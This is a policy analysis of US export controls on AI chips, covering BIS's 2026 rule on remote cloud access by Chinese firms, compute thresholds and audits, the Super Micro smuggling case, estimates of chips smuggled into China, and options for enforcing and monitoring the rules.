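In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who rents a processor sends data and gets back results, but never receives the processor. BIS treated software similarly. Letting a foreigner download a program was an export, but letting them use it on an American server was not, provided they received no code, license key or controlled technology.

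A Shanghai company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Indonesia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one such start-up, INF Tech, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips there to train systems for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia.

Reports suggest that China might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That would raise its total access to advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an IAPS brief on a bill about such rentals. The rented compute would also slightly exceed that of the 600,000 H200s that Beijing was keeping in Hong Kong.

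BIS had some power over chip rentals. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it could restrict cloud services through the conditions of a chip license. Americans also needed a license to help train a model for a company from an embargoed country if they knew that the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Neither power covered a Chinese company that openly rented chips from a foreign operator to build a commercial chatbot, unless the operator's chip license forbade it.

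### Earlier attempts to collect the information

The US government had already tried to learn about cloud customers and large training runs using laws other than export controls. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, in order to catch hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets.

The department published a detailed proposal three years later, under President Biden. A cloud company would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and make its foreign resellers do the same. It would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule.

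Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report plans to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if they trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. They also had to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, about the 8-bit speed of 50,000 H100s. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry. In September 2024 BIS proposed to collect these reports every quarter, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and the proposal never took effect.

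Both efforts covered computing inside the United States. A Chinese company renting chips in Virginia would have had to identify itself under the 2024 proposal. The 2026 rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it does not appear to cover an American data center that bought its chips domestically.

### How section 744.24 works

BIS added section 744.24 to its regulations, which controls advanced AI chips according to the customers of the data center where they will be used. It did not reverse its 2009 opinion, so renting a chip is still not an export. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer the chips if it knows that they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews applications case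 by case, without presuming denial.

About 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, reach this combined limit. About 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s would also reach it, judging by their peak 4-bit speed. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would have been far above it, with roughly seven times the permitted capacity if they were B200s.

The license requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. Suppose a distributor sells 4,000 H100s to a cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, that plans to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance. The distributor needs a license if it knows about the plan, or if the plan is very likely and it has avoided asking. If it asks, gets a convincing lie and sees no warning signs, it probably lacks the required knowledge, even though the cloud company knows the plan.

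The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer separately or to all of an operator's Chinese customers combined. One passage refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" and another to "companies". An operator that rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese firms is well below the limit for each firm but above it for all three together, so it would be cautious to count them together.

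#### Linked data centers

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. If an operator provides a Chinese customer with 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in a linked site in Indonesia, the total is about 14.2 million TPP, and the rule applies.

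Large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, so their small deployments in many countries could count as one. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider keeping the computing power that serves Chinese and other D:5 customers separate from the rest. This separation would also make monitoring easier, because an auditor could count the chips in the separate pool instead of reconstructing who used what from the records of a worldwide network.

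#### Later changes of use

Section 744.24 continues to apply after the first sale, when export rules often become less effective. Under US regulations, a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country can be a "transfer", even if the item stays where it is. An operator in Thailand that bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks therefore needs a license before it rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory, even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

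BIS also ruled out the *de minimis* exemption, under which foreign products with a small share of controlled American content can fall outside US rules, so a reseller cannot avoid section 744.24 by building American chips into a larger foreign-made system.

The control on later use is broadly worded, but enforcing it depends heavily on the operator's honesty. An operator can move a customer to different chips with a few commands, which leaves no shipping record. BIS would have to learn of the change from the operator's logs, an informer or the customer.

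#### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network shows next. BIS excluded them because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

The exception makes commercial sense but is hard to monitor. ByteDance, for example, uses recommender systems to choose videos and also trains language models, and it could use the same chips for both. An operator that relies on the exception needs to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is. If it rents out whole machines and lets customers install their own software, it may have to rely on what the customer tells it. Power use and network traffic could offer clues, but a regulator would need tests on real workloads before treating them as evidence.

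#### Ninety days for existing services

Data centers that were already providing more than the permitted capacity to D:5 or Macau companies must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions".

That is a serious threat to a growing cloud company that wants each new generation of Nvidia chips, but less of one to an operator that has all the chips it needs and a long contract with a Chinese customer.

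BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. Operators have an obvious defense, because BIS had told the industry since 2009 that cloud computing was outside its rules. This defense would be weaker for an operator that broke a specific license condition or lied about who would use the chips.

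### Licenses for five more countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

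Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The AI Diffusion Rule would have required inventories from its authorization holders only twice a year. Under the exemption, an American cloud company can expand in Johor without waiting for a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so section 744.24 still applies if the American company rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from its Johor site.

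The license may be the most useful part of the country requirement for compute monitoring, because BIS can attach conditions to it. BIS could require the Malaysian company to keep a customer list, report usage and admit auditors. An exempt American buyer has no license to attach those conditions to, though BIS has other powers over American companies.

BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system. This gives the Malaysian government a reason to supervise local data centers itself. It could also make the government reluctant to report violations it finds, since a large case might look like proof that it had tolerated them.

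### Identifying the customer

An operator has to know who owns a customer before it can apply section 744.24. BIS requires robust due diligence that covers direct and indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau.

Avellar and Grunewald's plan for stricter know-your-customer (KYC) checks on high-risk chip buyers shows what this might involve. The seller would collect the buyer's registration number, corporate structure, main shareholders and their stakes, executives, data center addresses and intended use. It would then check the names against US lists of restricted and sanctioned parties, usually with commercial software that also searches company filings for hidden links. The seller would sign a standard form and upload it with the evidence to a BIS website, where the agency could compare them with licenses and shipping records.

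The software's results depend on the quality of its data, and an outdated company register can make a front company look independent. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that the check works before a sale and cannot serve as continuing monitoring. This is a bigger problem for cloud companies than for chip sellers, because a customer can change owners or double its order halfway through a contract. A cloud company would need to repeat the check when either happened.

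### How much 760 H100s can do

The 12 million TPP limit applies only to capacity. To find out how much computing a customer has done, a provider can use the formula that Avellar and Grunewald recommend:

FLOP = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

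Suppose a customer rents 760 H100s for 90 days to train a model. At 16-bit precision, each H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for utilization:

989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 760 ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is a little under a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The next table compares it with thresholds for training, using the same speed and utilization.

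| Threshold | Operations | Time on 760 H100s | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological models under Biden's revoked order | 10<sup>23</sup> | About 4 days | 33 |
| Presumed systemic risk under the EU's AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | About 13 months | 3,250 |
| Other models under Biden's revoked order, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI | 10<sup>26</sup> | About 10.5 years | 32,500 |

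The US limit is therefore low enough, by a wide margin, to cover anyone renting a cluster to train a leading general-purpose model, but it does not stop a customer from training a capable smaller one. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 matches the H100's speed at this kind of arithmetic, so 760 H100s could supply those hours in about five months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, and the best models of late 2026 take much more compute than V3 did. The limit offers almost no protection against someone training a specialized biological model.

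A customer can also stay below a capacity limit while doing far more computing than one that exceeds it. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for three years stays below the limit but could perform about 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly three times the EU threshold. One that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit but does about 1/400 as much computing. BIS probably still had good practical reasons to choose capacity. An operator knows how many chips it will provide before it signs a contract, but learns the total computation only afterward.

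The limit will also cover more customers as chips improve, because reaching 12 million TPP already takes fewer than a third as many B300s as H100s. BIS repeatedly raised its supercomputer thresholds in the 1990s and early 2000s for a similar reason. This time it could wait longer before raising the limit, since the aim is to limit total computing power rather than block access to a particular machine.

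### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose regular checks of how much computing each customer has received, which they call compute provisioning audits. They had in mind a possible license condition that would forbid foreign cloud companies from selling more than a set number of FLOP to certain customers.

1. The cloud company collects its records of which chips it assigned to each customer and for how long, along with bills and any measurements of utilization or power use.
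2. It calculates the FLOP for each job with the formula above.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

The third step makes the accounts harder to falsify. In the 90-day example, the customer's bill should show 760 chips × 2,160 hours, or about 1.64 million chip-hours. If the company reports half as much computing but bills for all those hours, it has to explain why the chips sat idle. Because the bill has commercial consequences, a company that falsified it would also have to deceive its accountants and tax authorities or involve them in the scheme.

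The total is still an estimate. If the company does not measure utilization, it has to assume a figure, and a customer that achieved 50% instead of an assumed 40% would have done a quarter more computing than the audit showed. Numerical precision matters even more, because at the H100's 8-bit speed the same bill would correspond to 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Errors of this size are tolerable when a customer's total is a tenth of the limit, but an auditor would need better measurements for a total close to the limit.

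Checking compliance with section 744.24 is simpler because an auditor can leave utilization out of the calculation. The auditor needs the largest number of chips that Chinese and other covered customers could use at one time, which the same assignment records would supply.

Because provisioning audits are relatively invasive, Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting them to customers in places with a high risk of prohibited use who exceed a set number of chip-hours per quarter. Even an accurate audit would not reveal what a customer had trained, since a pharmaceutical company and a weapons laboratory could have identical chip-hour totals.

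### Customers who split their work

Suppose a Chinese laboratory wants 3,000 H100s and rents 600 from each of five unconnected cloud companies. Each company provides about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the limit. Over 90 days, each would calculate that it had supplied about 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The laboratory would have received about 9.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> in all, close to the EU threshold, and every provider's records could be accurate.

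The linked data center provision probably would not apply, because the five companies do not run their sites as a unified whole. They also might not know about each other. A provider that learned its customer was buying the same service from four competitors would have reason to ask questions, but the customer has no reason to volunteer this.

Splitting the training of a single large model between providers slows it down, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between separate companies' data centers are much slower than those inside one building. A laboratory can more easily split work that needs less coordination, such as testing different designs, generating training data or running a finished model for users. These tasks take up much of a laboratory's compute, so a customer can gain a lot from splitting even if it keeps its largest training run in one place.

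To detect splitting, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as American banks do when they suspect money laundering or fraud. A shared system could match customers by ultimate parent, payment account or beneficial owner and add up their chips. Matching names alone would not be enough, because the laboratory could use a different subsidiary for each provider.

Cloud companies would be reluctant to show competitors their customer lists. They could instead send the data to BIS, and BIS would reveal totals only when a group of related customers crossed the limit. But the system would need nearly every large provider to take part, because a laboratory could otherwise send its extra work to one that stayed out. Chinese-owned clouds with Chinese chips would have no reason to join.

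### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clear authority over the rental itself. Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons, two from each party, introduced *S. 3519* in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* in January 2026. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported only that the Act had passed the House. AIAIAI.FYI's list of the three chip measures in the December defense bill does not include it. If the Act does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

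The Act would still matter now that BIS has issued its own rule, because BIS can rewrite a regulation much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. The Act could also cover rentals that involve no export of chips, such as a Chinese company's use of a data center in Virginia.

The two chambers differ on which services to cover. IAPS compares three kinds of cloud service:

| Service | What the customer gets | Covered by the bills, according to IAPS |
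|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Machines on which to install its own software | House and Senate |
| Platform | Managed tools for building and training models | House, but not Senate |
| Software | A finished program or AI model | Apparently House, but not Senate |

Under the Senate's definition, a Chinese laboratory that could not rent bare machines might train the same model through a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms to the Senate bill, which seems right, since both services can provide the same chips.

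The House version raises a larger issue because it could let BIS control access to finished AI models. The US government relied on rules about military-intelligence users when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. IAPS found it unclear whether those rules covered people who only used a model online. The House text might settle that, but it would also give the executive branch power over much ordinary software. IAPS thinks Congress should set careful limits if it grants this power.

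The main burden on cloud companies would be paperwork. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* tells them to expect closer scrutiny of foreign users, stricter customer checks and record-keeping for individual transactions.

### Objections and early effects

Lawyers and policy experts have questioned both what the November rule requires and how the administration made it. BIS issued the rule without prior notice or public comment, which the Export Control Reform Act permits (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force. Secrecy before publication has some justification, since a public proposal would have given Chinese companies months to sign contracts and operators time to stock up on chips. But it also meant that BIS chose the threshold without public comment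 from data center operators.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS must now answer operators' questions about the rule and judge license applications under it.

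Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects of industry comments. The strongest complaint is that an operator can count its chips but may not be sure whether its network makes two sites "linked", whether several customers count together, or whether a mixed workload qualifies as a recommender system. BIS could answer these questions with worked examples without loosening the rule.

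It is too early to measure the effect on Chinese laboratories, because existing providers have until February 17 to get licenses. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 article in The Business Times, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Chinese laboratories have an interest in how Washington and Beijing perceive the damage. But the claim is plausible given how much compute China rents. If rentals add 60% to China's other advanced AI compute, losing all of them would cut the combined total by about 37%.

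The actual loss will probably be smaller. Customers can stay below the limit, split their orders or rent for exempt uses, and BIS may grant licenses to some providers. Beijing could also offset much of the loss by admitting the H200s in Hong Kong, although this would increase its dependence on American chips inside China. Chinese laboratories may prefer to rent from operators that check their customers less closely, so BIS will need to watch for unusual growth among small providers as well as the large ones it already knows.

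## Smuggling cases and the limits of the enforcing agency

The remote access rule works only if data center operators are honest about their Chinese customers, and most other conditions on chips also depend on honesty. Smugglers lie about who is buying, so BIS has to find the diverted chips itself or get a tip. The most detailed public account of such a scheme comes from a March 2026 case in which federal prosecutors charged three people tied to the American server builder Super Micro with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a license.

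### The Super Micro case

Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The scheme began around October 2023, and the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes its alleged route:

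1. Liaw and Chang, who worked with brokers serving customers in China, had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. The charges call it Company-1.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
3. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China.

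Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though not all of them necessarily reached China. The announcement gives a figure for the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. But the indictment, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), alleges that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers and that most of them ended up in China.

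As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly worked with Company-1 to control access during the audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data center space. The leases offered an innocent explanation for orders that looked too large for the buyer.

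The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, nonworking replicas of machines that had already gone to China. They used some during a Super Micro audit in August 2025 and again in December, when a Commerce Department officer inspected the site. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

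The Justice Department's announcement does not identify the tip or document that started the investigation. Suspicion had arisen in more than one place, and BIS had put its own hold on shipments to Company-1. Epoch AI notes that a long time passed between that hold and the public charges. Investigators may need that time to collect evidence, but meanwhile other sellers have no public warning about the buyer.

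Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November to March 2027 because Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

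On December 8, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that adds Shuwei Shao to the case. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that some of the diverted technology was for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its customers. Shao is a Chinese electronics executive who worked on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). In August, Taiwan also indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to cover up illegal server exports to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

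Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive says the accused deceived the company. It has cut ties with them, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. US law can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit. When deciding whether to charge a company, prosecutors also consider how well it tried to prevent the crimes and whether it cooperates.

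### Why the sales chain leaks

Smugglers benefit from how companies make and sell AI chips. According to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, most chips come from factories outside the United States, so American officers have little chance to intercept diverted ones. Each sale on the way to the user gives smugglers another chance to divert chips. The main distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final customer.

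Liability does little to stop these leaks because it depends on knowledge, and each company may know only the next buyer. Suppose a server builder sells servers to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller sells them to a new cloud company, which ships them to Shenzhen. The cloud company has broken US law, but it may have no assets to pay a fine, and its directors may be beyond the reach of US authorities. The reseller is liable if it knew of the plan or ignored strong signs of it. The distributor may never have heard of the cloud company, and the server builder may not have heard of the reseller.

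The law forbids sellers from deliberately avoiding learning inconvenient facts. But prosecutors will find it hard to prove that a company deliberately avoided a question that nobody in its industry normally asks. The Super Micro case is unusual because two of the accused were managers at the seller, so prosecutors don't have to trace knowledge up a chain of separate companies.

*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that Nvidia grew rich by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of its systems weighs nearly two tonnes. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" and blamed leaks in a vast supply chain. After that admission, Nvidia will find it harder to argue that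 a suspicious order gave it no reason to ask questions.

Caro's description leaves out some checks that do take place. Press reports describe a $120 million order by a Chinese appliance company that was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff. But the staff came to make sure that the equipment was properly installed, and Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case, in which a check on the customer worked better. Three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. The chip designer could not verify the end user, and the sale fell through.

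### Estimates of how many chips reach China

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This is probably Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 chips. ChinaTalk's similar figure of 452,000 is in H100 equivalents, a unit of computing power, and corresponds to about 378,000 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate in that unit is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute.

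Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 157,000. It discounts that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scales it up for smuggling that authorities and reporters haven't discovered. The scaling affects the estimate most. For example, 100,000 discovered chips would imply a true total of 125,000 if the discovery rate is 80%, but a million if it is 10%. Epoch AI considers any rate in that range plausible, and its central guess of 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

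On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumes roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Reporters can find sellers because selling restricted American chips is legal in China, but a seller may exaggerate its stock. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, found that online listings implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

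| Chips smuggled, with 90% ranges | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) |

The three estimates are not independent, and they are closer together than one would expect if they were. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its model of Chinese sellers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

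Two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of known cases. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, partly because press reports named other suppliers for Megaspeed. The December indictment connects Megaspeed with Liaw and Chang, so some chips may be counted twice, which would make the known total too high.

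Customs records provide a cruder check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have more reason to hide a shipment when it leaves Malaysia than when it arrives in China, which would explain the difference. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, so the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips. However, two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a port in a third country.

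*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government and company records and trade data to trace other routes, including purchases by Chinese universities. All this evidence makes it likely that more than 100,000 chips have been smuggled in total. It does not show whether smuggling grew or shrank during 2026, after investigators had disrupted several of the largest operations.

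### BIS's money and staff

BIS enforces the chip rules with a small staff that also covers aircraft parts, machine tools and other goods with military uses. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. In fiscal year 2023 it completed about 1,500 end-use checks, a record at the time. These are visits or inquiries to confirm that an item's location and use match its license. Agents who travel from the United States share this work with the officers abroad. Without them, each officer would have had to finish about one check every two working days.

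Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026. The Trump administration requested $450 million for 2027, and the Senate's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Either amount would be a large increase, but Company-1's purchases alone cost more than five times $450 million. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would fully close the gap in resources, and they also blame BIS's outdated technology. Officers abroad also need the host government's cooperation, which a larger budget cannot guarantee.

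Besides site checks, BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips from industry and companies' reports of their own violations to find smugglers, according to Tavenner. A single good lead may expose more smuggling than dozens of routine checks, so the number of checks is a poor measure of how much BIS can catch.

### What a random check can find

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip at a site. Suppose a data center should hold 10,000 chips and 10% of them are missing. A chip picked at random from the list has a 90% chance of being there. The chance that 22 chips picked this way are all there is 0.9<sup>22</sup>, or about 10%, so the inspector has about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing:

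Chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>number of checks</sup>

The size of the site hardly affects the result, so 22 checks would work about as well for 100,000 chips. The share of chips missing matters much more.

| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |

Sampling therefore detects large diversions well but often misses small ones. Even a 1% diversion at this site would be 100 chips, worth about $3 million at the price in the Super Micro case.

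The inspector has to choose which chips to check, because a host would pick only chips that are there. The inspector also has to be able to recognize replicas. If every missing chip has been replaced with a replica and the inspector only reads serial numbers, the inspector will find nothing wrong in 22 checks or in 2,000. An inspector who notices half of the replicas has a 68% chance of discovering that a chip is missing with 22 checks.

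A better test can therefore be more useful than a larger sample. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking whether the equipment works, looking for tampered labels and comparing the hosts' credentials with names submitted beforehand. The strongest test they describe is to turn on a chip and have it prove its identity with its cryptographic key, as it would in a location check. This would be awkward in a warehouse of boxed servers, but an inspector could unpack a few and plug them in. If every server were a replica, testing one would be enough to expose the scheme.

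Inspectors also need to know what should be at the site. BIS's records show how many chips a company has received, but they may not show how many it still has, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS could extend the inventory duty for data center validated end users to other companies. Even without an inventory, an inspector may notice that a site is too small for the chips it supposedly holds. Company-1 allegedly used false leases to hide such a lack of space.

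### A year of doubt about Chinese subsidiaries

From May 2025 to May 2026, some exporters were unsure whether they needed a license to sell to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023, and in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

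In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, BIS answered that the requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. BIS also allowed legitimate data center operators to keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice. It had a good policy reason for reading the requirement this way, since letting Chinese companies buy freely through subsidiaries would have defeated much of the purpose of the controls. But it could have prevented the confusion by adding a sentence to its announcement a year earlier.

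Suppose a distributor sold 1,000 B200s to a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary in late 2025 without a license. BIS can impose civil penalties for many violations without proving intent, so it might fine the distributor. A criminal conviction requires proof that the distributor acted willfully, and its lawyers would cite the May 2025 announcement in its defense. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates would not include the sale, because they cover only chips that physically entered China.

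### Remedies under debate

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could look for contradictions in the documents that exporters would upload to their proposed BIS website. The same system could compare customs records from different countries, as Epoch AI did for Malaysia. This would give inspectors more leads at little cost. But false documents can still agree with one another, and Avellar and Grunewald expect document checks alone to work mainly against less sophisticated smugglers.

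Congress could also hold a server builder liable for chips that disappear after a resale unless the company can show that it checked the later buyers. Sellers would then have a strong reason to require tracking in their contracts and to refuse resellers they do not trust. Honest small resellers could lose business. The law would also have to require more than formal procedures, since Super Micro's compliance staff held shipments and carried out audits, and the servers allegedly still reached China.

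A large smuggling scheme needs brokers, warehouse workers, shippers and accountants, and any of them might have evidence that an inspector would never find. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Securities and Exchange Commission already runs a similar program for financial fraud.

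A civil penalty under export law can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a $100 million diversion could lead to a $200 million fine and a whistleblower reward of $20 million to $60 million. A reward that large might persuade someone to give up a well-paid job and risk retaliation.

Because the government has to collect the fine first, rewards would work best when the tip implicates a large company with assets in the United States, and worst when it leads to a front company in Southeast Asia with no money. Congress could solve this by paying for useful tips from a general fund, whether or not BIS collects a fine in the case. BIS would also need staff to separate real tips from mistaken or malicious ones, and to act on them before the servers leave the warehouse.

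## Who could do the monitoring: agencies, auditors or an international body

BIS has too few people to visit every large buyer of AI chips, and a foreign government can turn its officers away. Private auditors could make many of the visits instead, and an international body might get into countries that would not admit American officials. But neither could fine a smuggler or cut off the supply of chips without help from a government.

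| | BIS | Accredited auditors | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Needs the host government's permission | Comes from a contract with the importer, within local law | Comes from an agreement with the host government |
| Expertise | Export law and investigations | Can hire engineers and local investigators | Has to build a staff or borrow one from its members |
| Independence | Serves US policy | Earn fees from the companies they check | Depends on who governs and funds it |
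| Secrecy | Can combine business records with intelligence, but foreign buyers may not want it to | Rests on contracts, and the same firm may work for competitors | Staff from many countries mean more chances for a leak |
| Power to punish | Fines, license refusals and referrals to prosecutors | None | Usually none, so member governments have to act |

### BIS as the inspector

Neither an outside auditor nor an international body could match the penalties that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose or the records it can see. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically, and Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officials can see these filings but the public cannot. An outside auditor would need BIS to set up a secure way of sharing them.

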